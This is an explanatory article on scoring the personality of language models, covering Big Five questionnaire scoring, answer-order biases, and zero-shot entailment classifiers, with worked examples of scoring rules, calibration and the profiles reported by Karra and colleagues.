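# Scoring the personality of language models with zero-shot text classifiers

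## Personality scales, free-form replies and classifiers that need no labelled examples

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to measure the "personality" of such models with tools from psychology, most often by giving the model a questionnaire written for people. In one line of this work, researchers instead give the model under study, the subject model, open questions or short statements and let it reply in its own words. A second model then converts each reply into a number on a personality scale. If the second model works only from the names of the traits and has never seen text labelled for personality, it is a zero-shot text classifier. The numbers for one subject model make up its profile. Researchers disagree about whether language models have traits at all, but the scoring method does not depend on the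 answer.

### The Big Five and the scoring of a questionnaire

The review *Self‐Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents* quotes the American Psychological Association's description of personality as an "enduring configuration of characteristics and behavior". Psychologists commonly summarise personality in five traits, the Big Five. Openness covers curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness covers order and self-discipline, extraversion covers sociability and energy, and agreeableness covers kindness and trust towards others. Neuroticism is a tendency to worry and get upset. Some questionnaires score emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, so that a high score is desirable on every scale.

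One widely used questionnaire has fifty items, ten per trait, from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of test statements. Each item is a short self-description, such as "Am the life of the party", which the respondent marks as Very Inaccurate, Moderately Inaccurate, Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate, Moderately Accurate or Very Accurate. Agreeing with that item raises the extraversion score, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "Don't talk a lot", lowers it.

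The IPIP scoring rule gives an ordinary item from 1 point for Very Inaccurate to 5 points for Very Accurate. On a reverse-keyed item, an answer that would normally score x scores 6 − x. The scale score is the sum of the item scores. Studies of language models tend to divide this sum by the number of items, which keeps the trait score between 1 and 5.

In an example with four extraversion items, a respondent marks "Start conversations" as Very Accurate (5) and "Am the life of the party" as Moderately Accurate (4). They mark "Don't talk a lot" as Moderately Inaccurate (2, reversed to 4) and "Keep in the background" as neither (3, unchanged by reversal). The sum is 16 and the trait score is 4.0. Without the reversal, the sum would be 14 and the trait score 3.5.

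Mixing the two kinds of item encourages people to read each statement. It also limits how much a respondent who agrees with everything distorts the scores, but only where the two kinds are balanced. On the fifty-item form, they mostly are not. The table uses the published key to give the trait scores of a respondent who marks the same option for all fifty items.

| Trait | Ordinary items | Reverse-keyed items | Always "Very Accurate" | Always "Very Inaccurate" |
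|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 5 | 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Agreeableness | 6 | 4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Conscientiousness | 6 | 4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Emotional stability | 2 | 8 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Openness | 7 | 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 |

One of these respondents looks imaginative and highly strung, the other calm and incurious. Neither has read a single item.

### Why researchers let models answer freely

Some language models answer questionnaires this way. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) presented personality items to OPT, a family of base models from Meta, and shuffled the order of the answer options. (A base model is trained only to continue text, while chat assistants are trained further to follow instructions.) With Very Accurate in first place, one OPT model had a mean openness score of 2.62 and a standard deviation of 1.97. With Moderately Accurate in first place, the mean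 was 2.81 and the standard deviation 0.98. Both the spread and the mean's distance from the midpoint of 3 halved, and the other four traits show the same pattern. A model that always picks the first option would produce these figures, because Very Accurate scores 5 or 1 on every item and Moderately Accurate scores 4 or 2. The openness score therefore came from the scoring key, which determines whether each item gets the higher or lower value.

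Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested whether 43 models favour an option because of its letter, using 25 questions from a US census survey instead of personality items. They defined a model's A-bias on a question with k options as the probability that it answers "A", averaged over the possible orders of the options, minus 1/k, so a model without this bias scores zero. Every model had a substantial A-bias, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer tended to give the same letter throughout. Averaging over option orders cancels the bias, and for the base models it left a nearly uniform spread over the answers. If personality items behave like census items, a base model that picks options will produce a profile set by the scoring key or, after the correction, a score of about 3 on every trait.

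Chat models follow the answer format better, but their choices also change with it. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) reversed the direction of the scale for ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2 on a 300-item questionnaire, and the trait scores changed greatly under some prompts. Human scores barely change when the scale is reversed. In *LMLPA* (2024), Zheng, Wang and colleagues reversed the scale for OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo on the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI), another standard questionnaire, and 16 answers changed. Weighted kappa, an agreement statistic that is 1 for identical answers and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.401. The effect also occurs outside personality questionnaires. In *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), inverting the options of a depression inventory moved GPT-4o mini and a Llama model into different severity bands, while a Qwen model's score rose slightly.

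Prompt wording also affects whether a model answers. *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits* (2024) found that some models responded to certain items with a scripted reminder that they were an AI. Adding the line "Answer as if you were a person" got the models to answer items they would otherwise have refused.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) shuffled the order of the statements rather than the answer options, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's BFI scores did not change. The experiments on option order used models that have since been replaced, so the size of that effect in current models is an open question.

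Even stable answers may be a poor guide to what a model writes for its users. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, ranked the Big Five traits of eight open-weight models once from questionnaire answers and once from the probability that each model assigned to prewritten replies to real user queries. Two questionnaires of different lengths agreed well with each other, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. The average correlation between questionnaire answers and reply probabilities was only 0.26 for the long questionnaire and 0.11 for the short one. Correlations based on only five traits are noisy, and those for individual models ranged from −0.50 to 0.90 on the long questionnaire. But the gap appeared again when the team ranked ten personal values, where chance affects the correlations less.

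Free-form elicitation removes the answer options. In the simplest version, the questionnaire statement is the prompt and the model continues from it. Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022) used this method in *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models* because picking an option was "not directly feasible" for a text generator. Zheng and colleagues instead rewrote all 44 BFI items as open questions beginning "To what extent do you" and asked for a one-sentence answer with a reason. Their prompt still told the model to use one of five words from "always" to "never". Reversing the order of those words changed GPT-4-Turbo's choice on eight questions. In one of the eight, the meaning had not changed. The model first wrote that it "never" produces disrespectful text, then that it "always" strives to be respectful. With that case corrected, kappa was 0.730, well above the 0.401 for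 ticked options but short of full agreement.

### Why free text needs a rater

An option ticked on a personality scale is already a number, but a free-form reply has to be converted into one. Karra and colleagues prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with "I don't talk a lot." One continuation described an introvert, while another ended with the wish to "be able to talk a lot". To include these replies in a trait score, someone has to decide how extraverted each one is.

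People can score free-form replies by hand, and *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) calls this the gold standard for open-ended output. But hand scoring is difficult when there are many replies. Karra and colleagues ran their fifty statements thirty times per model, which produced 1,500 replies for each of six models. Word-counting software is cheaper. The best-known program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, counts words in categories such as negative emotion, which earlier research had linked to neuroticism in human writers.

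The usual approach in machine learning is to train a classifier on labelled examples. These are scarce for personality, because either the writer has to take a personality test or many readers have to judge the text. Song and colleagues used a dataset of prewritten replies in which 681 human raters validated 520 pairs of query and reply. Some collections of human writing are labelled, such as student essays with the writers' Big Five scores, but a student's essay and a chatbot's answer are different kinds of text. Song and colleagues avoided labelling open replies because they consider it too prone to error, and used reply probabilities instead. To answer that objection, anyone who scores free text with a classifier needs evidence of the classifier's accuracy.

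### Classification by entailment

Zero-shot classification works around the shortage by using a model trained for another task, natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model receives two pieces of text, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Large training sets unrelated to personality exist for this task.

Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, proposed treating classification as NLI. An ordinary classifier stores its labels as index numbers, so "sports" might be class 6, and the classifier doesn't use the word itself. Yin and colleagues put the word into a sentence, "this text is about sports", and used that sentence as the hypothesis and the text to classify as the premise. If the NLI model judged that the text entailed the sentence, the label applied. Adding a label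 then requires only a new sentence, with no new training examples.

In personality scoring, the premise might be a reply that includes the words "I'm more of an introvert". Karra and colleagues used the hypothesis template "This response is characterized by {label}". The reply entails the hypothesis when the label is "introversion" and contradicts it when the label is "extraversion". When the label is "openness", the correct verdict is neutral, because being introverted implies nothing about curiosity. An NLI model used this way is called an entailment classifier. It returns probabilities rather than a single verdict, and a formula converts them into a trait score between 1 and 5.

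Yin and colleagues tested their method on topics, emotions and emergency situations such as a need for water or shelter. They did not test it on personality, which is harder to classify. A single sentence can express anger outright, but a trait is a tendency over many occasions, and one reply shows how the model behaved on only one of them.

### Classifier as rater and classifier as respondent

Studies of model personality have used entailment classifiers in two ways. Karra and colleagues used a classifier to score replies written by GPT-2 and other subject models. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) gave the questionnaire to the classifier itself. They presented an NLI model with each item and the verbal options, from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly", and took its entailment probabilities over those options as its answer. Because no other model wrote replies,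 the resulting profile describes the NLI model itself.

The roles of rater and respondent are easy to confuse because the software is nearly the same. Zheng and colleagues use BART, a model from Facebook's researchers, as a measuring instrument, while Pellert and colleagues measure BART itself as one of their respondents. *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, correctly describes the Pellert study as questionnaire answering, but a few paragraphs later lists it among the studies that classify a model's replies. The distinction matters because it affects whether a person can catch an error. If a rater misreads a cheerful reply as hostile, the subject model gets the wrong score, but a human can find the mistake by reading the reply. When a respondent's probabilities look odd, there is no reply to check, so they become part of its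 profile.

Both uses date from 2022, when Karra and colleagues and an early version of the Pellert study appeared. Karra and colleagues also mention a 2020 project that applied zero-shot classification to human questionnaire responses. Many researchers have since moved to language-model raters, which are generative models prompted to score a text. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (2024) collects the prompts that such studies use, including an instruction to rate a user on all five traits from 1 to 5 and "Provide only the numbers." Zheng and colleagues tried BART, GPT-4-Turbo and a Llama 3 model as raters of the same 44 replies, then used GPT-4-Turbo for the rest of their work.

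### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge a test by its reliability and its validity, and the same terms apply to a classifier's scores.

Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated. For language models, the reports conflict. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found little variation over five repeated tests under neutral conditions, while *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that scores varied widely from one measurement to the next and shifted strongly when the input changed. The disagreement may be partly due to what each team held fixed, since the trait scores in *PTCBENCH* also moved when the researchers placed the models in different locations or events. Internal consistency, a related quantity, is how closely the items of one scale agree with each other. Researchers usually measure it with Cronbach's alpha, which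 for the BFI in people ranges from 0.79 to 0.87 across the five traits, according to *The Big Five Personality Traits as Predictors of Negative Emotional States*.

Construct validity is how well a score reflects the property it is named after. A test can be reliable without it. For example, an OPT model that always picks the first option will get the same openness score every time if the order of the options stays the same.

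Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same trait. In people, BFI scores agree with scores from other Big Five questionnaires. For a classifier, the natural comparison is with human ratings of the same replies.

A measure of a trait has discriminant validity if it is distinct from measures of other traits. A classifier might give every friendly reply high scores for agreeableness, extraversion and emotional stability. It could then agree well with human raters on each trait while measuring only friendliness.

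## How an entailment classifier turns one reply into a trait score

The arithmetic that turns an entailment classifier's outputs into a trait score is simple enough to do by hand, and doing so shows how a reply unrelated to a trait can score high on it.

### From a reply to three outputs

One GPT-2 reply from Karra and colleagues begins "I'm more of an introvert". To score it for extraversion, the software gives the NLI model the reply as the premise and "This response is characterized by extraversion" as the hypothesis. NLI models accept only a limited length of text. If the pair is too long, the sample code on the documentation page for Facebook's *bart-large-mnli*, a popular NLI model, shortens the premise and leaves the hypothesis whole, so the end of a very long reply has no effect on its score.

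The model returns three numbers called logits, one each for entailment, neutral and contradiction. A logit can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. With e, n and c for the three logits,

P(entailment) = exp(e) / (exp(e) + exp(n) + exp(c)),

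and likewise for the other two.

Suppose the introverted reply gets e = −3, n = 0 and c = 4 for the label "extraversion". The exponentials are 0.05, 1 and 54.6, so the probabilities are 0.1% for entailment, 1.8% for neutral and 98.1% for contradiction. Real outputs can be even more one-sided. SHAP's *Multi-Input Text Explanation*, a tutorial for a program that explains model predictions, runs a BART model on a premise about a boy jumping on a skateboard on a bridge and the hypothesis that the boy skates down the sidewalk. The model gives contradiction a probability of 99.95%.

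The neutral verdict matters in personality scoring because a study that scores every reply on all five traits will have many neutral pairs of reply and label. A reply about tidying a desk, for example, is neutral towards "extraversion". *Building Efficient Universal Classifiers with Natural Language Inference* (Laurer, van Atteveldt and colleagues, 2023) explains that crowd workers made much of the training data by reading a text and writing hypotheses to fit each of the three verdicts.

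### The original proposal

Yin and colleagues relabelled the neutral examples in their NLI data as non-entailment and trained BERT, a language model from Google, to choose between entailment and non-entailment. They tried hypotheses that used the label's name and others that used its dictionary definition. In the emotion and emergency tasks, the system's output was "none" if the text entailed no hypothesis.

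In the strictest test, the system had no training examples for any of the labels. An ensemble of three such models put 45.7% of the texts from Yahoo Answers under the right one of ten topics, compared with 10% for always giving the same answer. The ensemble scored 25.2 on emotions and 38.0 on emergencies by F1, a measure with a maximum of 100 that penalises both missed labels and false alarms. It recognised "water" and "food" fairly well but struggled with "regime change" and "infrastructure". Yin and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the abstractness of those labels, a quality that the names of personality traits share.

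These are early results, and later classifiers do better. Laurer and colleagues trained a newer model on NLI data together with 28 ordinary classification datasets. On tasks left out of training, it performed 9.4% better on average than a model trained on NLI data alone.

A model that performs well on NLI may still classify text poorly. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*, trained BERT five times on the same NLI dataset with different settings and random seeds. All five versions reached between 90.0% and 90.8% accuracy on NLI, but their accuracy on the Yahoo topics ranged from 26.9% to 50.2%. BERT models trained on this dataset also relied heavily on individual words, keeping 84% of their predictions in a sentiment test when the team shuffled the words of each text. Two models with similar NLI accuracy could therefore give the same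 reply different trait scores, so a study needs to name the model it used, which Karra and colleagues do not do.

### What the standard software computes

The best-known implementation is the zero-shot classification pipeline from Hugging Face, a company that distributes machine-learning models and software. The pipeline's developer explains the calculation in Hugging Face's *New pipeline for zero-shot text classification*. The pipeline runs the NLI model once for each label and combines the logits in one of two modes.

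In single-label mode, the labels compete. The pipeline takes the entailment logit of each of the k labels and applies softmax across them:

p(label i) = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₖ)).

In multi-label mode, the pipeline scores each label separately by comparing entailment with contradiction:

p = exp(e) / (exp(e) + exp(c)).

It also uses this second formula whenever there is only one label, because a softmax over a single number is always 1.

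Facebook's page shows both modes on the sentence "one day I will see the world". With the labels "travel", "cooking" and "dancing", single-label mode gives 0.994 to "travel" and about 0.003 to each of the others. Multi-label mode, with "exploration" added to the list, gives 0.995 to "travel" and 0.938 to "exploration". These add up to more than 1 because multi-label mode scores each label separately.

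Neither formula uses n, the neutral score. A comment in the code on Facebook's page reads "we throw away 'neutral'". The page credits the method to Yin and colleagues, but they counted a neutral verdict as a sign that the label does not apply.

Choosing the wrong mode can create a profile by itself. R Documentation's *Zero Shot Classification (Experimental)* describes a version for R, a programming language for statistics, that uses single-label mode by default. If a researcher gives it all five trait names at once, the five probabilities add up to 1, so the trait scores add up to 9 after conversion to the 1-to-5 scale. The average is therefore 1.8 for every reply, and a reply that is warm, organised and curious cannot score high on all three traits.

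The score also depends on whether the NLI model has two outputs or three. Laurer and colleagues, like Yin and colleagues, merged neutral with contradiction, so their classifier has two. Informers, a Ruby version of the pipeline, uses such a model's "not entailment" output in place of contradiction. With the same settings, multi-label mode therefore ignores neutral if the model has three outputs but counts it against the label if the model has two.

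### Three scoring rules

Karra and colleagues considered three ways to get a trait score from these outputs. All of them end with the same conversion,

score = 1 + 4p,

so a probability of 0 becomes a score of 1, 0.5 becomes 3 and 1 becomes 5. The rules differ in how they calculate p.

The one-label rule uses a single label for each trait, such as "extraversion", and compares entailment with contradiction as in multi-label mode:

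p = exp(e) / (exp(e) + exp(c)).

The separate-poles rule uses a label for each end, or pole, of the trait, such as "extraversion" and "introversion" or "conscientiousness" and "disinhibition". It first calculates a probability for each pole with the one-label formula. With H for the high pole and L for the low pole, it then puts the two probabilities through a softmax:

p = exp(p_H) / (exp(p_H) + exp(p_L)).

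The competing-poles rule uses the same pairs of labels but applies softmax directly to their entailment logits, as in single-label mode:

p = exp(e_H) / (exp(e_H) + exp(e_L)).

Karra and colleagues chose the competing-poles rule for their experiments. They rejected the one-label rule because a low probability could mean either that the reply contradicts the label or that the two are unrelated. They objected to the separate-poles rule because its probabilities leave out the neutral output, so a low value does not show that the reply and the label are unrelated. They expected competition between the poles to avoid both problems.

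But the complaint about the neutral output applies equally to the competing-poles rule they chose, which also leaves out the contradiction output. One advantage of this rule is that if a reply is irrelevant to the trait and the two entailment logits are equal, p is 0.5 and the score is 3, the middle of the scale.

The table applies the rules to four replies with made-up logits, listed in the order entailment, neutral, contradiction.

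| Reply | Logits for "extraversion" | Logits for "introversion" | One-label score | Separate-poles score | Competing-poles score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly introverted | −3, 0, 4 | 4, 0, −3 | 1.00 | 2.08 | 1.00 |
| About tidying a desk | −1, 4, −2 | −1, 4, −2 | 3.92 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| About the weather | −3, 4, −3 | −4, 3, −4 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.92 |
| Sociable in some ways, solitary in others | 4, 0, −3 | 4, 0, −3 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

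For the desk reply, the full softmax gives neutral a probability of 99.1%, entailment 0.7% and contradiction 0.2%. The one-label rule drops neutral and compares only the other two. Entailment is 2.7 times as probable as contradiction, so p is 0.73 and the score is 3.92. If the entailment and contradiction logits were swapped, the score would be 2.08. Under this formula, irrelevant replies can get any probability, not just the low ones Karra and colleagues worried about. Yin and colleagues count neutral as non-entailment, which would turn the original logits into p = 0.007 and a score of 1.03. That is no better as a trait score, since it would make a reply about a desk look extremely introverted.

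The separate-poles rule gives even the clearly introverted reply a score of 2.08. Softmax is designed for logits, which can take any value, but here its inputs are probabilities, which can differ by at most 1. The result always lies between 0.27 and 0.73, so the score cannot fall below 2.08 or rise above 3.92. Dividing p_H by the sum of p_H and p_L would restore the full range, and Karra and colleagues may have intended something like that, although their text specifies a softmax.

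The competing-poles rule gives the weather reply 3.92, although the reply entails neither label. The probability of entailment is 0.09% for both "extraversion" and "introversion", and the other two probabilities also match. The three logits for one label are all a little higher than those for the other, but by the same amount, which does not change the result of a softmax. Training on NLI rewards correct probabilities, so it does not directly control this difference. The competing-poles rule compares logits across hypotheses, so the difference changes its score. Karra and colleagues do not report logits, so it is unclear how much this affected their scores.

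Comparing the entailment probabilities of the two poles instead of the logits would give the weather reply a score of 3. This change would not help if both probabilities were tiny but unequal. For example, 0.09% for "extraversion" and 0.03% for "introversion" would still give a score of 4.

A score of 3 is also hard to interpret, because the competing-poles rule gives it both to the reply about a desk and to the reply with strong evidence on each side. When Karra and colleagues scored whole documents, most scores were close to 3. They attributed this to conflicting traits and sentences with no trait content, and scored sentences or short paragraphs instead.

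### Why a probability is not an amount of a trait

Even if the classifier's probabilities were always right, the formula 1 + 4p would treat uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as a matter of degree. A 4 on an ordinary questionnaire item means that the respondent finds the statement moderately accurate, whereas a 4 from the classifier means that the label applies with a probability of 0.75.

"I'm more of an introvert" is a mild statement, but there is little doubt about what it means. A good classifier will give "introversion" a very high probability, so the extraversion score will be close to 1, the lowest possible. A reply that describes a month without speaking to anyone suggests much stronger introversion, but the writer might have been ill or at sea. A classifier could reasonably put the probability of introversion at 0.8, for an extraversion score of 1.8, so the milder reply would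 get the more extreme score.

Training encourages this because NLI data record only whether a hypothesis follows from a text, not how strongly it applies. The extra datasets that Laurer and colleagues added don't help. The preparation steps they list include reducing star ratings to positive and negative sentiment, so a model has the same target for a favourable review as for an ecstatic one. The steps also include removing texts on which annotators disagreed or felt unsure, which are the texts most likely to teach a model when to give intermediate probabilities.

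Probability may still rise with intensity, since strong statements are often easier to recognise. The scores would then rank many replies in roughly the right order, but the distances between them would still be distorted. Under the competing-poles rule, raising the difference between the two entailment logits from 0 to 3 lifts the score from 3.00 to 4.81, while raising it from 3 to 6 adds only 0.18. A classifier that produces large logit differences will therefore push most scores close to 1 or 5, even when the replies are moderate.

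Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, argue that uncertainty in classification comes mainly from the ambiguity of the task rather than from missing knowledge. On that view, a score near 3 means that the reply is hard to classify, not that it came from someone of average sociability.

A classifier can measure degree only if its labels name degrees. One sentiment dataset in Cook and Song's tests has such labels, including "very positive" as well as "positive". If a classifier returned a probability for each of five ordered levels of extraversion, the score could be the average level, weighted by those probabilities. A classifier that gave 90% to level 4 and 5% each to levels 3 and 5 would produce a score of 4.0, so high certainty about a moderate level would give a moderate score. However, an NLI model may not be able to tell neighbouring levels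 apart. Karra and colleagues introduce the method with an example hypothesis that includes degree, "This post reflects a high level of openness", but the template they used for scoring tests only whether the label characterises the reply.

### Keeping the neutral output

A researcher can easily recover the discarded output by running the NLI model directly instead of through the pipeline. Laurer's sample code in *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli*, the documentation page of another NLI model, prints the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction.

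A simple way to use them with one label is to count entailment as 5, neutral as 3 and contradiction as 1, and to average these values by probability:

score = 3 + 2 × (P(entailment) − P(contradiction)).

The desk reply then scores 3.01 instead of 3.92, which removes the false extraversion, and the clearly introverted reply scores 1.04. The score still does not distinguish a reply with no evidence from one with mixed evidence, so the neutral probability should be reported next to it.

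### Abstaining

The alternative is to give irrelevant replies no score. Yin and colleagues' "none" category works this way, and some language-model raters have a similar option called "nondistinguishable". For a pair of poles, the rule could be to score a reply only if at least one pole has an entailment probability above 50%. The replies about the desk and the weather would then get no score, and the clearly introverted reply would keep its score of 1.

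Irrelevant replies can change an average considerably. If a subject model gives five clearly introverted replies and five like the desk reply, the one-label rule produces a mean extraversion score of 2.46. Excluding the irrelevant replies lowers the mean to 1.00. It also shrinks the sample, especially for subject models that often give evasive answers.

A threshold on confidence helps only if the classifier is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. This property is called discrimination and is often measured with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct classification has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which classifications are correct. Cook and Song tested eleven generative language models as zero-shot classifiers on five datasets. Confidence calculated from the probabilities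 of the label's words had an average AUROC between 0.74 and 0.77, depending on the method. The average was only 0.57 to 0.66 for confidence taken from the models' written estimates or from sampling several answers. The study's models were not entailment classifiers, but the results show that a threshold on even the better kinds of confidence lets many errors through.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the labels it assigns with a probability of 0.8 should be correct. Calibration is separate from discrimination. In Cook and Song's tests, asking models to choose a phrase such as "Very confident" gave the best calibration overall but significantly worse discrimination.

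The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a number T before the softmax. Researchers choose T using a set of labelled examples. A T above 1 makes an overconfident classifier's probabilities less extreme. If the entailment logits of the two poles differ by 2, the competing-poles score is 4.52 without scaling and 3.92 with T = 2.

Temperature scaling leaves the classifier's top label unchanged, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, so it cannot reduce accuracy. With two poles, it also keeps the replies in the same order. But it can reverse the order of two subject models, because a model's profile is an average over its replies. Suppose the logit differences in favour of extraversion are 8 and −1 for model A's two replies, and 1 for both of model B's. Without scaling, B has the higher mean score, 3.92 to A's 3.54. With T = 4, A has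 the higher mean, 3.64 to B's 3.25.

Changing the temperature cannot move a score from one side of 3 to the other, so temperature scaling cannot correct a classifier that leans towards one pole. Platt scaling can, because it multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another, and the added number shifts the point at which the classifier switches labels. Neither method recovers the neutral output if its only input is the difference between the two entailment logits, so the weather reply and a mildly extraverted reply with the same difference will still get the same score.

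Calibration can also make classifiers easier to compare. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that calibrated confidences became comparable across models, which would let a study apply one abstention threshold to several classifiers. But both calibration methods need labelled examples, and the zero-shot classifier was used because labelled personality text is scarce. A small set of hand-scored replies would be enough to start with, since temperature scaling fits only one number and Platt scaling fits two.

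Those labels should preserve disagreement between raters. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) calibrated three sizes of NLI model on examples with a single correct answer, then tested them on ambiguous examples that 100 people had judged. The temperature that best matched the spread of human judgments was roughly 2 to 3.5 times the one fitted to single answers. Calibration on majority labels had left the models far too confident, which in personality scoring would push the scores of ambiguous replies towards 1 or 5.

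With labels from many raters, p would estimate the share of readers who think the label applies, not how extraverted the reply is. If every reader agreed that a reply was slightly extraverted, a perfectly calibrated classifier would give it a 5.

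## From scored replies to a personality profile

A profile of a whole model combines hundreds of trait scores, so it also depends on how researchers prompt the model, which part of each reply they score and how they average the results. Karra and colleagues go through all of these steps in a study published in 2022 and revised in 2023.

The team prompted the models with each of the fifty IPIP statements thirty times, because these models choose their words partly at random. Each continuation could be up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. A zero-shot classifier scored each continuation with the competing-poles rule. The trait score was the median over "all the respective statements", which appears to mean the 300 continuations of the ten statements for that trait.

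### The published profiles

The 2022 version covers OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 and two research models from 2019, Transformer-XL and XLNet. The revision adds GPT-3.5-Turbo and Meta's LLaMA. All six are old, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives the 2022 medians, followed in parentheses by the uncertainties that Karra and colleagues report.

| Model | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability | Openness |
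|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.07 (0.60) | 3.41 (0.73) | 3.18 (0.39) | 3.15 (0.46) | 2.97 (0.47) |
| GPT-3 | 3.94 (1.10) | 4.19 (1.14) | 3.66 (0.77) | 2.79 (1.11) | 3.78 (1.06) |
| Transformer-XL | 3.43 (0.69) | 3.86 (0.66) | 3.96 (0.78) | 3.36 (0.74) | 4.02 (0.83) |
| XLNet | 3.63 (0.91) | 3.64 (0.87) | 3.73 (0.64) | 3.01 (0.70) | 3.55 (0.71) |

Karra and colleagues conclude that GPT-3's text reflects a more generous and empathetic personality, and that Transformer-XL is the most emotionally stable of the four models. The uncertainties are so large that they probably describe the spread of individual replies, not the precision of the medians. Running each statement thirty times reduces the effect of random sampling, but each trait is still scored from ten statements, and a different ten might give a different median.

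The models also generated text under different settings. GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet sampled from only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, while the settings listed for GPT-3 include no such limit. This may explain some of the difference between GPT-3 and the others.

Comparing one model's traits with each other is even harder, because the human average differs from trait to trait. *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models* (Caron and Srivastava, 2022) gives norms for the same fifty items from about a million respondents. Converted to the 1-to-5 scale, the human median is 3.9 for openness and 2.9 for emotional stability, so a person who scored 3.5 on both would be less open but more emotionally stable than most people. These norms apply to ticked options, not classifier scores, so we can't tell whether 3.78 is a high openness score for GPT-3.

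Caron and Srivastava also tested GPT-2. They inserted "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" or "always" into each statement and took the word that made the whole sentence most probable as the answer. On the 1-to-5 scale, GPT-2 scored 3.9 for conscientiousness, 3.8 for openness, 3.5 for emotional stability, 3.4 for agreeableness and 3.1 for extraversion. Openness ranks second here but last in the table above, and the rank correlation between the two profiles is zero. A correlation over five traits is very noisy, and Caron and Srivastava's method is biased toward words that are common in the training data. Still, both methods used the same statements on a model named GPT-2, and the results give no evidence that they measured the same thing.

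### Which part of a reply gets a score

GPT-2's replies often contained several sentences, so Karra and colleagues compared three ways of scoring a reply. They scored the whole reply, scored only its first sentence, or scored each sentence separately and took the median.

They measured the effect with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into another. For two sets of scores of equal size, it is the average gap between scores of the same rank. For GPT-2, the distances between scoring methods ranged from about 0.25 to 0.61 points. The extraversion medians of GPT-2 and XLNet differ by 0.56 points, so the choice of text unit can matter about as much as the choice of model. This comparison is rough because two distributions with the same median can still have a large Wasserstein distance if their spreads differ.

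The choice made no difference for GPT-3, Transformer-XL and XLNet, whose replies were all single sentences. When the team scored whole replies, it therefore compared several sentences from GPT-2 with one sentence from each of the other models.

One GPT-2 reply to "I feel comfortable around people" contains a sentence about "just enjoying myself and being around people", followed by "A lot of that comes with me". Suppose the classifier gives the first sentence 4.6 for extraversion and the second, which has no clear meaning by itself, 3.0. Using only the first sentence gives a score of 4.6, while taking the median of the two gives 3.8. Scoring the whole reply at once might give either of these or a different number, because the classifier processes the sentences together.

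Taking the median over sentences also pulls the scores of longer replies towards the middle of the scale. If three sentences of a reply score 5 and four have no trait content and score 3, the median is 3, although the mean is 3.86. When Karra and colleagues scored whole documents instead, the scores also drifted towards 3, so neither method is reliable for long texts.

*Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (2022) concludes that an NLI model is likely to do well on a whole premise if the premise fits within the input limit and the hypothesis is short, because the model can then interpret each sentence in context. Splitting the premise helps when it is too long, or when a researcher wants to know which sentence produced the verdict. The training data matter too. In *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020),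 models trained on premises of several sentences mostly outperformed a model trained on single-sentence premises at answering questions about longer passages.

For most chatbot replies, this favours scoring the whole text with a classifier trained on passages, but it does not make replies of different lengths comparable. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), the language model GPT-4.1 Mini scored interview transcripts that averaged about 3,000 words. Cutting the transcripts to the first 1,000 or the first 100 words significantly changed the scores on all five traits. A study that compares a terse model with a talkative one should therefore also compare them on replies of equal length.

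### What the questionnaire prompts change

Karra and colleagues asked whether GPT-2 inherits its traits from its training text. They scored the test set of WebText, the OpenAI collection that the training text came from, and compared it with text that GPT-2 wrote without a prompt. On extraversion, the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores was only 0.048. When GPT-2 continued the questionnaire statements instead, the distance rose to 0.630.

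They took the small distance as evidence that GPT-2 had inherited the traits of its training data entirely. But GPT-2 was trained to produce text like WebText, and similar texts get similar scores from any scoring method. A program that counted commas would also have found a close match. The result shows that GPT-2 imitates its training data well, but not whether the classifier measures extraversion.

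The larger distance is more informative about the profiles. With the same model and classifier, changing the prompts moved the scores by more than half a point on average. Karra and colleagues accept that the prompts and the training data together influence the result. A profile therefore partly measures the wording of the fifty statements.

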